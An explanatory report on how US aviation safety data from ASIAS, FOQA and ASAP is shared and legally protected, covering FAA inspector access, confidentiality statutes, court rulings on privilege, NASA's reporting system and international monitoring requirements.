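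The FAA uses the name ASIAS for both the confidential program and a public website where anyone can search accident and incident records. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, the website's accident data from the NTSB goes back to 1982. The website contains none of the airlines' confidential data. People outside the industry learn what the confidential program has found mostly when the FAA publishes a safety alert. The first such alert, in 2014, was a warning about wing flaps during take-off.

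The NTSB has more access than the public, but only on request. Under a November 2012 agreement, it can ask ASIAS for help with an accident in the United States involving an American airline. The purpose, ISHN (2012) reported, is to find out whether the accident was unique or a sign of a wider risk. Investigators first ask informally whether ASIAS has useful data. If it does, they make a formal request, and a joint working group meets at MITRE to study the data. In return, the NTSB gives ASIAS related data from its archive of crash recorders.

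The investigators can't publish what they learn unless the board agrees, and no party may use the confidential data to judge an individual contributor's performance. Rosenkrans illustrates this with two accidents. In the first, a jet runs off the end of a runway after its crew are slow to deploy the spoilers, the wing panels that help it stop. The NTSB could not use pooled data to compare that crew with the industry norm. In the second, ice in the fuel system causes a jet to land short of the runway. The board would probably let the NTSB publish a comparison with other airlines' experience, because it would concern how a system works and would not single out a crew or an airline. If the board refuses, investigators still know where to look for their own evidence. But the public might never learn that a crew's mistake was common, which could greatly affect how people understand the accident.

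### Inspectors without the national figures

FAA inspectors are the most likely to act on a safety trend, because each oversees particular airlines. But the Office of Inspector General found in 2013 that most of them never saw any confidential ASIAS data. The FAA's roughly 70 accounts belonged mainly to people who managed ASIAS or served on its board, on CAST or on a working group. Each account gave access only to the parts of the portal its user had permission to see, such as study results, and none gave access to the airlines' raw recordings.

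Access to the data was also restricted within FAA headquarters. One office identified national safety trends and turned them into instructions for inspectors. Its staff told the auditors they couldn't do this effectively without the airlines' data. The FAA officials who ran ASIAS said they couldn't give that office direct access because the data was confidential.

The auditors surveyed 893 inspectors and analysts. Of the 475 who replied, 292 knew something about ASIAS, and 216 of those (74%) believed that access to national trends would improve their oversight. This shows considerable demand, but the 74% can't be applied to all inspectors, because more than a third of respondents had never heard of ASIAS or didn't know what it could do, and people who cared about the subject may have been more likely to answer.

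Some airlines let their FAA inspectors see internal safety data. AeroSafety World describes quarterly briefings at which airlines presented trends without handing over the recordings. An FAA inspector also usually sits on the committee that reviews an airline's pilot reports. But inspectors lacked information about other airlines. If carriers across the country were having trouble with one type of aircraft, an inspector whose airline was about to introduce it might not find out. A few inspectors joined ASIAS studies under strict non-disclosure rules. Others attended InfoShare, but the FAA did not give them copies of the slides.

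The FAA answered that airlines had never supplied the data for surveillance, and that ASIAS would fail if they stopped volunteering it. This is a strong argument against giving inspectors an airline's records, but a weaker one against giving them national trends, which name no airline and were all the auditors recommended sharing. Airlines might still object that a trend could lead inspectors to look for the same fault in their fleets, so that volunteered data would indirectly lead to a penalty. But ASIAS is also meant to find faults before an accident, and the FAA accepted the recommendations. In 2009 it had promised to send inspectors trends from pilots' reports by the end of 2010, then moved the date to December 2015. In its reply to the audit, it promised to identify useful trends by September 2014.

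A follow-up audit in 2021 found that the FAA still did not give inspectors access to national trends, though it did send them some ASIAS information, HSToday reported. Most inspectors still didn't use the public part of the system, because they had little guidance on it and could get similar data from other FAA databases. The FAA again agreed to the auditors' recommendations, with a final deadline of June 2022.

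The FAA has a large role in ASIAS. It pays for the program, helps to choose the questions and receives the answers. It shares that role with the companies and unions whose data it is, and a third party keeps the records. The label "regulator-only access" is therefore misleading. In 2013, a safety manager at US Airways could compare the airline's approaches with the industry's, while most of the FAA inspectors who oversaw airlines could not.

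### ASIAS 3.0 and the FAA's internal platform

The division between the FAA and the airlines' data has become harder to trace since the FAA began modernising ASIAS in 2025. ICAO's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Aviation Safety and Efficiency* (2026), which the United States presented at a June meeting in Cairo, announced the new version, ASIAS 3.0. It also described the Aviation Safety Intelligence Platform (ASIP), which the FAA developed for its own safety management. The paper calls the two systems "two sides of the same coin", and they share computing infrastructure and AI tools.

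ASIP and ASIAS 3.0 share a platform but serve different users, and access controls separate them. ASIP serves the FAA, which has been bringing together safety work that five parts of the agency used to do separately. ASIAS 3.0 serves the joint analysis that the FAA carries out with the industry. Members can analyse data inside secure enclaves, which are closed areas of the system. According to ALPA, each airline will have its own enclave, where it can use the ASIAS tools on its own data. The American paper also contains a promise that data sharing will remain voluntary, and that the data will remain de-identified and be used only to improve safety.

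Under the plans in the June paper, information flows mainly to the airlines. Members can access ASIP data, combine it with their own safety data and produce their own benchmarks. The paper doesn't list any new right for FAA staff to see members' records. But it describes ASIP as the "internal prognostic layer for ASIAS 3.0", which suggests that ASIP analyses at least some of what ASIAS produces. It is unclear whether that means individual records or only pooled results, and ICAO's September 2026 version of the paper doesn't clarify this.

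ASIP includes an assistant called Ask ASIP, built on a large language model, which lets analysts query the data in plain English. A board that can debate seven studies in five years can't approve every question an analyst types. If such an assistant could access the members' data, the airlines' protection would depend on which data it could search and how detailed its answers were, and much less on the board's approval of each study.

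MITRE probably still holds the airlines' confidential data. ALPA named it in 2025 as the leader of the redesign, and in July 2026 ASIAS still presented it on its website as the main partner responsible for protecting what members submit. But the system may be moved. MITRE has written that the FAA plans to "modernize and migrate the system" with its help, without saying where the system will go. Neither version of the American paper mentions MITRE. The FAA has already moved its public ASIAS website to an ASIP address, though that site holds only public databases.

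None of these documents states whose computers hold the airlines' records under ASIAS 3.0. If MITRE holds them, the FAA needs MITRE's cooperation to see them. If they are on a platform the FAA runs, access permissions may be the only barrier, and the FAA could change those more easily than its agreements with more than 200 operators.

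## Which American laws protect the data, and where do they stop?

Access permissions and agreements with MITRE provide part of an airline's protection, and federal law provides the rest. The law has separate rules for three risks: the FAA might punish the airline or its pilots for what the data reveals, a journalist or competitor might obtain the data through a public records request, and victims' families might demand it in a lawsuit after a crash. It protects airlines well from penalties and records requests, but much less well in lawsuits.

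### What the FAA gave up in 2001

Protection from punishment began as a letter from an FAA administrator. In December 1995 the airlines asked the agency to turn it into a regulation, presumably because a later administrator could withdraw a letter. Airlines and pilots' associations eventually warned that they would quit their monitoring programs if they didn't get one. Congress told the FAA in April 2000 to propose a rule, and in October 2001 the agency adopted it as section 13.401 of its regulations.

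Under the rule, an airline that wants protection must send the FAA a plan that describes which data it will collect and analyse, how it will correct problems and report those corrections, and how it will give the FAA aggregate data. If the FAA approves the plan and the airline follows it, the agency may not use the flight data, or statistics drawn from it, in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees. An airline may also run a program without approval, but then it doesn't have to give the FAA data and gets no protection. The FAA expected the extra work to take about an hour a month, since the airline would only be sending statistics it had already produced.

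The protection does not cover criminal or deliberate acts. The rule does not define "deliberate", which could matter because crews sometimes knowingly depart from procedures for ordinary reasons. A pilot who realises at 400 feet that an approach is unstable but lands anyway to save time has arguably acted deliberately, though flight data alone would rarely prove this because it doesn't show intent.

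The fiercest argument in the rulemaking was over a distinction between "punitive" and "remedial" enforcement, which the final rule dropped. In its July 2000 proposal, the FAA offered to give up only punitive enforcement, meaning fines and fixed-term suspensions. It wanted to keep remedial enforcement, which included grounding unsafe equipment and revoking the certificate of an unqualified pilot or airline. The agency argued that it couldn't promise in advance to ignore evidence that someone was unfit to fly. The law also required it to order compliance whenever it found continuing violations. It considered such cases unlikely, and none had come up in its demonstration program.

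The proposal would have barred the FAA from using flight data to suspend a pilot for 30 days but allowed it to use the same data to end the pilot's career. Most commenters objected strongly, including the main airline and pilot associations. They wrote that the clause "utterly destroys the spirit, intent, and operational effectiveness" of any monitoring program. One commenter added that existing rules already barred the use of cockpit voice recordings for either kind of penalty. Officials elsewhere in government worried instead that less enforcement would weaken the incentive to obey the rules. The FAA sided with the airlines and pilots. It dropped the distinction between penalties and kept only its condition that it must first approve the program.

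The FAA can still withdraw approval if an airline neglects to correct an adverse trend, lets a pattern of violations continue after a warning, or wilfully breaks the rules. The airline has the main responsibility for deciding what needs correcting, so withdrawal is the agency's last resort when the two disagree. The sanction is mild, because the airline loses protection only for data it obtains afterwards and may continue the program without approval.

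FAA inspectors can also look for violations themselves. Suppose the invented airline reports that 12% of its approaches to the airport among the hills are unstable. The FAA can't fine the airline based on that figure, but it can send an inspector to ride in the cockpit on that route and can then act on any violation the inspector sees. The FAA wrote in 2001 that it fully expected to direct its inspections this way. The rule therefore allows volunteered statistics to lead indirectly to penalties, as some airlines fear.

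The rule restricts only the FAA. In its 2000 proposal, the agency noted that prosecutors could still use monitoring data in a criminal case. It also acknowledged fears that airlines would discipline pilots over the data and that the data would increase airlines' liability after an accident, but said it had no power to resolve either concern. Agreements with the pilots' unions cover discipline, and the courts decide liability.

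### Keeping the FAA's copy out of public records

Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), so statistics that an airline sends to the FAA might become public. Congress addressed this in 1996 with section 40123 of the federal transportation code, which forbids the FAA to disclose certain voluntarily provided safety information. The ban applies only if the administrator finds that disclosure would discourage people from providing the information, that the information helps the FAA carry out its safety duties, and that withholding it is consistent with those duties. The ban also covers any agency that receives the information from the FAA.

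The FAA implements the law through part 193 of its regulations, which lets it issue an order designating a whole category of information as protected. It did this for monitoring data in April 2003 with order 8000.81, *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Information as Protected*. Until then, airlines had kept even their aggregate data on their premises, although since November 2001 the enforcement rule had protected them from penalties and called for them to provide it.

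The order covers flight data, aggregate data from a single airline, an airline's reports on its findings, and the corrections it makes. It also covers pilots' identities, though the FAA did not expect to receive any. Each submission must carry a warning label. The FAA may still publish the names of airlines with approved programs and release de-identified summaries to explain a rule change or warn others about a widespread problem. It may also release data to support enforcement against criminal or deliberate acts.

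An industry commenter asked the FAA to protect any other data that an airline submitted with its monitoring data. The FAA refused because an airline could then have made almost any document confidential by submitting it with the monitoring data. The airline's approved plan sets the boundary by listing in advance what counts as monitoring data. The FAA also admitted that airlines feared leaks by FAA staff, which no designation could rule out. It planned to expand sharing in stages and show at each stage that its safeguards worked.

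In 2012 Congress protected several named programs directly, so the FAA doesn't need to make findings or issue an order. Section 44735 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code bars the FAA from publicly releasing information from flight data monitoring and from the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), through which airline employees report safety problems and their own errors with limited fear of punishment. The ban also covers audits in which observers watch crews on ordinary flights, and studies based on any of this material, including those from ASIAS "or any successor program".

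At first, the section applied only to information that a company submitted voluntarily and that no other law required. Monitoring data is an unusual case under that test, because an airline with an approved program must supply aggregate data. The FAA reasoned in its 2003 order that the data was still voluntary because no airline had to have a program.

In 2024 Congress extended the section to anything submitted in connection with a safety management system, the formal process by which a company identifies hazards and controls risks. The public has no right to see what an airline submits to the FAA through this process, even if a regulation requires the airline to have such a system. Confidentiality for this information therefore no longer depends on whether the airline volunteered it.

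The 2024 amendment also extended the ban to other federal agencies that receive the information from the FAA. It did not change the NTSB's power to investigate accidents or the board's own duty not to disclose safety information that people provide voluntarily.

### The exception for de-identified data

Section 44735 does not protect de-identified information. The U.S. Code defines de-identification as removing everything "likely to establish the identity" of the people or organisations that submitted the information. This exception lets the FAA publish a national rate of unstable approaches, which identifies no airline. But it is awkward for a system like ASIAS, which relies on de-identified records, because a supplier's claim to confidentiality under this section weakens as the supplier removes more identifying details.

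The definition limits the problem, because removing names is not always enough to de-identify data. If a nameless record of one flight gives the route and the minute of landing, someone could probably identify the airline from a flight schedule, so the record would not count as de-identified and the FAA still could not release it. An average over a million flights would count. Between those extremes, whether data counts depends on what other information someone could use to trace the source, and that can change after the airline submits the data.

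A record that loses protection under section 44735 does not automatically become public. The FAA might still be able to withhold it under an order based on section 40123, which has no such automatic exception. Under order 8000.81, the FAA "may" release de-identified summaries for certain purposes, but it doesn't have to. For an airline that wants more certainty, it is simpler not to give the FAA flight-by-flight records.

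### The order of October 2026

The newest order protects the work of the US Aviation Safety Team (USAST), which now oversees ASIAS. The FAA proposed the order in August 2025 and finalised it on October 28, 2026. An earlier FAA order, *Commercial Aviation Safety Team Safety Enhancements* (2005), protected information about whether companies were following that team's voluntary recommendations. The new order also covers the earlier stages, when government and industry are still deciding whether a hazard is real.

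The *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) lists nine categories of information that the FAA proposed to protect. They include meeting records, early risk assessments, and everything submitted to the national register of safety issues, including the name of whoever raised an issue. The FAA argued that this material might be incomplete or unreliable, and that companies would stop raising concerns if the public could read it too soon. NATA (2025), a trade association for aviation businesses, supported the proposal.

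That argument is strongest for a suspicion nobody has checked yet, but the proposed protection has no time limit. An issue in the register becomes public only after USAST has validated it and included it in an approved safety campaign. If USAST decided that a reported hazard was not worth pursuing, outsiders might never learn that anyone had raised it, and so could not question the decision. The public could know that the industry had agreed on a remedy, but the proposal also protects information about which companies adopted it and how well it worked.

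The proposal's broad exclusions covered possible crimes, substance abuse, intentional falsification, reckless or intentional conduct, and information that would "generally demonstrate a lack of care, judgment, or responsibility". Read literally, that last phrase could describe many honest accounts of a mistake, the kind of report the FAA wants people to submit. The agency almost certainly did not mean to exclude them all, but the wording might make a cautious company hesitate.

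The final order kept the main features of the proposal, according to *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026). Information that participants outside the FAA provide voluntarily is generally exempt from FOIA requests and may stay protected indefinitely. Ryan lists exclusions for possible crimes, falsification, recklessness, substance abuse and "certain other misconduct", so it is unclear whether the final order kept the phrase about lack of care. The FAA may still release de-identified or aggregated information to explain changes in its rules or pass on safety findings.

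### The airline's own copy in a lawsuit

These laws restrict what the FAA may do with its copy of the data, but they don't give an airline a general right to withhold its own copy from a court. Section 44735 concerns disclosure "to the public by the Administrator" and does not mention lawsuits against airlines.

In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, in a stage called discovery. The documents need not be admissible at trial themselves, as long as they could reasonably lead to admissible evidence. An airline can refuse only if it has a privilege, which is a legal right to withhold relevant information. For example, a privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer.

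Families of crash victims have good reason to use discovery. The NTSB investigates accidents publicly, but plaintiffs' lawyers argue in *The Erosion of Secrecy in Air Disaster Litigation* (2023) that relevant facts often first emerge in lawsuits. They have a stake in that view, since one of them helped win a $7.1 million verdict over the 2006 crash at Lexington. But an airline's internal records can show how much its managers knew beforehand, which a crash investigation may not.

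The best-known court decisions concern ASAP reports. If a report is the FAA's only source of information about a violation, the agency takes no action. Airlines have argued that pilots would stop writing candidly if a lawyer could later read their reports.

### Cali and a new privilege

An American Airlines flight crashed near Cali, Colombia, on December 20, 1995, killing 159 people. More than 130 lawsuits went before one federal judge in Florida, and American refused to hand over 23 documents from its ASAP program. The judge protected the documents in *In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20, 1995* (Marcus, 1997), but for a different reason from the one American preferred.

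American relied mainly on the "self-critical analysis" privilege, which some courts had accepted for companies' frank reviews of their own conduct. Marcus found that this privilege suited reviews a company carried out mainly for its own use. American lost the privilege because it had shared its reports with the FAA and the pilots' union, as the program was designed to do.

Marcus then considered whether to create a new privilege. The Supreme Court had done so in 1996 for conversations between psychotherapists and patients, and Marcus applied the same tests. Confidential reporting helped the airline, the pilots and the FAA, and the public had a strong interest in safer flying. The plaintiffs would also lose little evidence, because pilots who expected lawyers to read their reports might never write them. No state had recognised such a privilege, but Marcus found broader support for confidential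 safety work, including in the 1996 law that restricted what the FAA could disclose.

The plaintiffs first argued that pilots would keep reporting anyway, because a report could save them from an FAA penalty. Marcus answered that pilots also reported hazards that involved no violation, and immunity gave them no reason to do that. The plaintiffs then offered to keep the reports under seal and remove the pilots' names, but Marcus thought pilots would still hold back if their words could be used against their colleagues and employer. Finally, the plaintiffs warned that airlines could hide evidence of any known danger by channelling it through ASAP. Marcus took this more seriously, but expected controllers, regulators or the airline to record serious errors elsewhere.

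The result was a qualified privilege. American had to show the documents to the judge in private, and the plaintiffs could still obtain them by proving a substantial need for them and undue hardship without them.

### Lexington and Clarence Center

Other federal courts did not follow Marcus. After 49 people died in the wrong-runway crash at Lexington, their families' lawyers asked the airline, Comair, for certain ASAP reports. In January 2008, a magistrate judge ordered Comair to produce them. Comair objected, and the district judge ruled on the objection the following month in *In re Air Crash at Lexington, Kentucky, August 27, 2006* (Forester, 2008). He upheld the order, according to Claims Journal's *Aviation Officials Say Kentucky Ruling Could Jeopardize Safety Reporting* (2008).

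*Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008), by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains the Lexington court's reasoning. Courts in Colorado in 2005 and New York in 2007 had already held that the FAA's regulations limited disclosure by the FAA but gave airlines no privilege in litigation. The Lexington court agreed, and added that giving reports to the plaintiffs under a confidentiality order was not the same as releasing them to the public. It also rejected the self-critical analysis privilege and the newer privilege from the Cali case.

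The FAA had filed a brief in favour of confidentiality, as had Southwest Airlines and a national pilots' union, Insurance Journal (2008) reported. Forester was unmoved and compared Comair's argument to "cymbals banging together very loudly". Prater, the president of the pilots' union, said that the ruling could destroy ASAP nationwide. Comair handed over the reports in March, according to AIN's *Comair Ruling Threat Safety Says RAA* (2008).

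The program survived, and five years later most of the airlines in ASIAS were supplying reports from their pilots. That is good evidence against the most alarming prediction, but it doesn't show whether pilots became more guarded in what they wrote.

The next major ruling came in a lawsuit over the February 2009 crash of a Colgan Air flight at Clarence Center, near Buffalo, which killed 50 people. The plaintiffs asked for all of Colgan's ASAP reports since 2005, and the airline relied on the Cali privilege. Skretny (2013), in *Neill v. Colgan Air, Inc. et al*, ordered Colgan to produce the reports.

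Skretny did not deny that disclosure might discourage reporting, but he reasoned that Congress and the FAA had considered that risk and chosen not to create a privilege. Congress had restricted the use of cockpit voice recordings in court but had not done the same for ASAP reports. To Skretny, this suggested that judges should not create a privilege for the reports either, particularly as the Supreme Court had warned them against creating privileges lightly.

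The judges therefore drew opposite conclusions from the same legislation. Marcus took the 1996 disclosure law as evidence that the country valued confidential safety reporting, and so as support for a privilege, while Skretny took it as the limit of the protection Congress was willing to give. Skretny's reading gives more weight to what Congress enacted, and later courts have favoured it. But Marcus had a point about incentives that the later rulings don't fully answer, because a confidentiality order keeps a report from the public but not from the lawyers suing the pilot's employer.

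By the time of the Colgan ruling, section 44735 had been law for 21 months. Skretny did not mention it in his reasoning on the ASAP reports, and Colgan had based its claim of privilege solely on the Cali decision. The ruling therefore didn't test the newer law directly. An airline could still argue that by strengthening the protection in 2012, Congress showed it wanted to keep these reports out of court. The wording makes that argument difficult, because Congress again restricted the FAA without covering the airlines' own copies.

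### Would a court treat flight recordings differently?

These cases were about what people wrote. No published ruling seems to address whether an airline must hand over its FOQA recordings, but the FAA said in 2000 that its enforcement rule would not prevent a court from ordering their release.

Marcus's main reason for a privilege applies less well to a flight recorder, which keeps measuring details, such as the descent rate, that a worried pilot might leave out of a report. Marcus also noted that the self-critical analysis privilege typically covers opinions and impressions, not objective facts, and flight data consists almost entirely of facts. The airlines' best reply is that the program is voluntary in the United States. An airline worried about lawsuits could stop monitoring or keep its data for a shorter time, and evidence would be lost, as it is when a pilot doesn't write a report.

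Even a statutory privilege may not keep a cockpit voice recording from an opposing party in a lawsuit. Holland & Knight (2010) describe a case in which a court ordered the audio released to the parties. The NTSB had finished its investigation, so disclosure could no longer interfere with it, and the court observed that the recording is often the only neutral evidence of a crash. The court also issued a protective order limiting who could hear the audio, to protect the crew's privacy and the fairness of a future jury.

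The plaintiffs may not need the monitoring program's data on the flight that crashed, because the crash recorder provides it. They would need the program for data on earlier flights. If an airliner crashed at the invented airport among the hills, their lawyers would want to know that 12% of the airline's approaches there had been unstable, when the managers first saw that figure, and what they did about it. De-identification would hide the earlier crews but not the rate. The airline could use the same records in its defence if it had briefed its crews and changed its procedures, but if it had done nothing, it would find it hard to claim that it didn't know about the problem.

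## Why do pilots and airlines take part, and must it be voluntary?

An airline that monitors its flights creates records that a plaintiff's lawyer may later read, and a pilot who reports a mistake puts it in writing. American law requires neither the monitoring nor the reporting, so participation depends on airlines and pilots trusting whoever receives the information. In 1975 the FAA opened a reporting program, but pilots trusted the agency so little that nobody used the program.

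### How NASA came to collect the reports

On December 1, 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in a storm. Its crew misunderstood a controller's clearance, descended too early and hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ridge. They reported it through United's internal program, and the airline warned its own pilots. But according to NASA's *ASRS*, an account of the reporting system that grew out of the accident, there was no way to pass the warning on to other airlines.

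United had also told the FAA that its crews found the wording of such clearances confusing. Linda Connell, a former director of ASRS, says in *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), that the agency "said it didn't know what to do with the information".

The FAA started its own voluntary program on April 30, 1975, but after six months it had received no reports. Connell recalled that the pilots' union ALPA told the FAA it could not be the one to receive reports and proposed NASA instead. The FAA could fine or suspend anyone who confessed to it, while NASA had no power to punish and wanted the reports for its research on human error. The two agencies signed an agreement that August, and ASRS began work in April 1976. The FAA pays for ASRS, as it pays for MITRE's work on ASIAS, but NASA handles the reports.

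NASA also had a committee of people from across aviation help develop the system. They promoted it within their own unions and associations, and NASA attributes the program's wide acceptance largely to the committee's members.

### What the FAA promises people who report

Section 91.25 of the FAA's regulations bars the agency from using a report to NASA, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action. The only exceptions are accidents and criminal offences.

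The FAA may still learn of the mistake in another way. Suppose a pilot strays below an assigned altitude and a controller notices. The agency can investigate and find that the pilot broke a rule. But under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), its current guidance, it will not fine the pilot or suspend their certificate if they meet four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
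- It involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The report form has a strip that identifies the reporter. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the reporter as proof of filing and keeps no copy. But if the report describes an accident or a crime, NASA passes it to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA states that there has been no breach of confidentiality since NASA began running the system.

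Reporting has grown enormously since the FAA's failed attempt. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million reports, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), with 8,846 arriving that February alone. Nobody can say how much of this growth came from using a neutral recipient and how much from the strong immunity for reporters that James Dow, then the FAA's deputy administrator, insisted on, because both changes came at about the same time. Immunity is clearly not the whole explanation, since AOPA found that about 42% of reports have nothing to do with broken rules. That supports Marcus's point in the Cali case that pilots also report hazards when immunity gives them no reason to.

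### What a pilots' union asks of an airline

The FAA's promises do not stop an airline from disciplining its own pilots, so unions negotiate separate agreements on flight data. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) publishes a model, the *Template Agreement for a Flight Data Analysis Programme (FDAP)* (2023). Real agreements vary, but the template shows what pilots want.

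It gives the union seats on the monitoring team and makes its representative the gatekeeper, who cannot also hold a management job overseeing pilots. The team must agree unanimously before it identifies a crew. The union representative then notifies the pilots and tells them they can bring someone from the union to any interview.

Pilots can refuse an interview, and the airline may not punish them for it. The team can ask a pilot to take extra training, but it may not be a test the pilot could fail, and the airline may not use it as discipline. Nothing goes in the pilot's personal file.

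The template also covers data requests from outsiders, such as aircraft manufacturers and regulators. The airline may share de-identified data if it notifies the union each time. If the data is useful only when linked to particular flights, the airline needs the union to agree to the terms. This gives pilots some control over sharing outside their company. Either side can revoke the agreement after a proven misuse of data.

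Pilots also want someone to check that the airline keeps its commitments. In March 2026, the FAA asked for comments on whether to continue collecting information about FOQA programs. ALPA, the pilots' union, had refused to send reports to the FAA in 1975, but its safety chair supported continuing the collection. Jangelis (2026), in *Notice for Public Comment*, wrote that the plan an airline submits for its program "helps build pilot trust" and that the FAA should keep reviewing established programs as well as new ones, to ensure their quality and consistency.

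### Four airlines lose their reporting programs

Pilots' trust in their employers had broken down before. By the end of 2008, more than 70 U.S. operators had ASAP reporting programs, but pilots at four airlines no longer took part, according to AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009). Delta's pilot program had ended in 2006, and those at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways lapsed in late 2008. American's program, which began in 1994, was the oldest in the country, and other airlines had copied it.

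All four disputes were about whether and when an airline could penalise a pilot who had admitted a mistake. NBC DFW reported that the pilots' union at American accused the company of using the program to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses. The union wanted stronger job protection for pilots who came forward. Wider contract negotiations may also have played a part, since the program ended in the middle of them, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Regrets American Airlines' Safety Program Demise* (2008).

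Under the rules, each program expired after two years unless the airline, the union and the FAA all agreed to renew it. Either side in a labour dispute could end the reporting by not signing the renewal.

The FAA and the NTSB publicly urged the airlines and unions to settle. Delta, which had merged with Northwest in October 2008, agreed in January 2009 to a revised program like the one Northwest already had. American and its union restored their program in March. The Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009) quotes William Voss, who led the foundation, calling it "the last big program" to return. Both programs came back when the company and the union reached an agreement, without a court or regulator imposing one.

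Voss wanted to abolish the two-year renewal, and a safety manager at American thought the problems would probably never have arisen without it. Rory Kay, ALPA's safety chair at the time, disagreed. He argued that managers and union officials change, and new people have to establish trust again. Kay had a point, because a renewal date gives pilots a regular opportunity to object to how a company has treated them. But the renewal requirement also had a serious drawback. Delta went more than two years without its pilots' reports, and the hazards they might have described were still there while the lawyers worked.

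Under the FAA's 2003 order, FOQA programs have no renewal date and continue until the airline ends them or the agency withdraws approval. This makes them more durable, but it doesn't guarantee that pilots will trust them. *Pilots*, a Seattle Times report by Gates, describes a dispute at Horizon Air, a regional airline in the north-western United States. The pilots' union alleged that managers had "maliciously and improperly" used protected flight data against a crew after an event in the summer of 2018. According to the union, everyone on the FOQA team then resigned, including the company's own representatives. The airline denied the allegation. A spokeswoman said the company did not know who the crew were and had never punished a pilot over an event found through FOQA.

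The two accounts can't both be right, but outsiders couldn't check them because the records that might settle the matter were confidential. The union and Horizon's chief executive opened talks, but he soon moved to another job, and the union feared it would have to start again. Meanwhile, a vice president was warning senior pilots that the airline would have an accident if it did nothing about a lax safety culture. A monitoring program should help settle such arguments, but it can't if one side believes the other is misusing the data.

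### What each side gets in return

Besides protection, people need a reason to join, and one reason for pilots is that they get information they can use. An Alaska Airlines captain told Gates that after a 2002 FAA directive, the airline instructed its Boeing 737 crews not to deploy the spoilers above 270 knots. FOQA data showed 45 breaches the next month. The airline posted that figure for its pilots, and the following month there was one breach. This is one captain's recollection, but it shows how a program can change behaviour without punishing anyone.

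Airlines that join ASIAS get access to its benchmarks and closed meetings, and small operators may gain the most. A company with its own business jets is considered very busy if it makes 1,000 flights a year, which is too few to produce reliable rates for uncommon events. *Peripheral Vision* (Rosenkrans, 2015) describes how such companies began to join, which let them study pooled figures from millions of airline flights. Steve Charbonneau, who chaired the safety committee of the National Business Aviation Association, used the members' portal to assess the risk of running off the end of a runway at Chicago's Midway Airport and learned which runways had the problem.

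Joining costs nothing, but members must regularly supply at least one type of de-identified safety data. They may not use what they learn for commercial, competitive or punitive purposes, or in litigation, and may not discuss it on social media. Only members can see the benchmarks, so companies have a selfish reason to contribute, which is probably more dependable than public spirit.

Airlines have a stronger incentive to join than to share everything, though. An operator can meet the minimum with written reports alone, which helps explain why so many member airlines supplied no flight data in 2013. If ASIAS had shown flight data benchmarks only to members that supplied flight data, more members might have connected their flight data programs, or some might have left.

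The FAA receives statistics and warnings that it could not easily get through inspections, though without the operators' names. Corey Stephens, an FAA analyst who was recruiting members for ASIAS in 2015, said that some members had left after mergers or bankruptcies, but none because of misuse of data.

### Where the law requires monitoring

Many people in the industry conclude from this history that such safety programs have to be voluntary. For flight data monitoring, we can test that conclusion by looking at other countries.

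ICAO has long required a flight data monitoring program for aeroplanes above 27,000 kg, and it used to recommend one above 20,000 kg. ICAO's *Amendment 49 to Annex 6 Part I Related to FDAP* (2024), which took effect that November, extends the requirement to aeroplanes above 15,000 kg with more than 19 passenger seats, if they receive their first certificate of airworthiness on or after January 1, 2027. ICAO made the change after a study by its safety group for the Americas and an analysis of accident data. Hong Kong's Civil Aviation Department has adopted the new text and quotes it in its 2025 guide to monitoring.

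The change matters most for regional aircraft. The 50-seat jet that crashed at Lexington in 2006 had a maximum weight of about 23 tonnes, which was below the old compulsory threshold. The standard will cover a new aircraft of that size from 2027.

A country can opt out of an ICAO standard by notifying ICAO that its own rules differ, so the United States can leave flight data monitoring voluntary. The European Union has made it compulsory for aeroplanes above 27,000 kg and for some helicopters that fly to offshore platforms. The EU rule for aeroplanes, which Britain has kept as the UK CAA's *ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring-aeroplanes*, requires a monitoring program that is "non-punitive" and protects the sources of the data.

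Monitoring doesn't have to be voluntary. Airlines across Europe are required to do it, and they still make agreements with their pilots. It can be mandatory because recorders keep working whether or not the crew approves of the program. But the pilots' model agreement, written for airlines around the world, including those that have to monitor, still lets any pilot decline an interview to explain what happened.

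The American approach leaves gaps. An FAA list that appears to date from about 2010 shows that Delta had both FOQA and ASAP for its 799 aircraft, while Atlas Air, a cargo airline that flew Boeing 747s, had neither. A 747 is many times heavier than ICAO's threshold. Every major American airline now has a monitoring program, so the remaining gaps are probably among smaller and more specialised operators, which may also be least able to find problems in other ways.

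But a legal duty doesn't guarantee a good program. Twenty years after ICAO's standard took effect, EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025) listed serious weaknesses in the European rules. The rules set no minimum performance for collecting, processing or analysing the data, and no minimum set of risks to look for, so an airline could comply with the law and still miss an important hazard. After an Airbus A340 had a serious incident on take-off at Bogotá in 2017, French investigators asked EASA to ensure that European airlines monitored for long take-offs.

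EASA has set minimum standards that apply from 2027. Airlines should detect within 10 flights or 22 days that an aircraft has stopped supplying data, and fix the fault within 120 days. They should process at least 80% of collected flights within 22 days or before the aircraft makes 10 more flights, and cover a core set of risks. Industry experts helped write these standards, and EASA relaxed several after airlines and others commented. Even where monitoring is compulsory, the regulator seems to need airlines' cooperation to make it useful.

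### Compulsory reports and "just culture"

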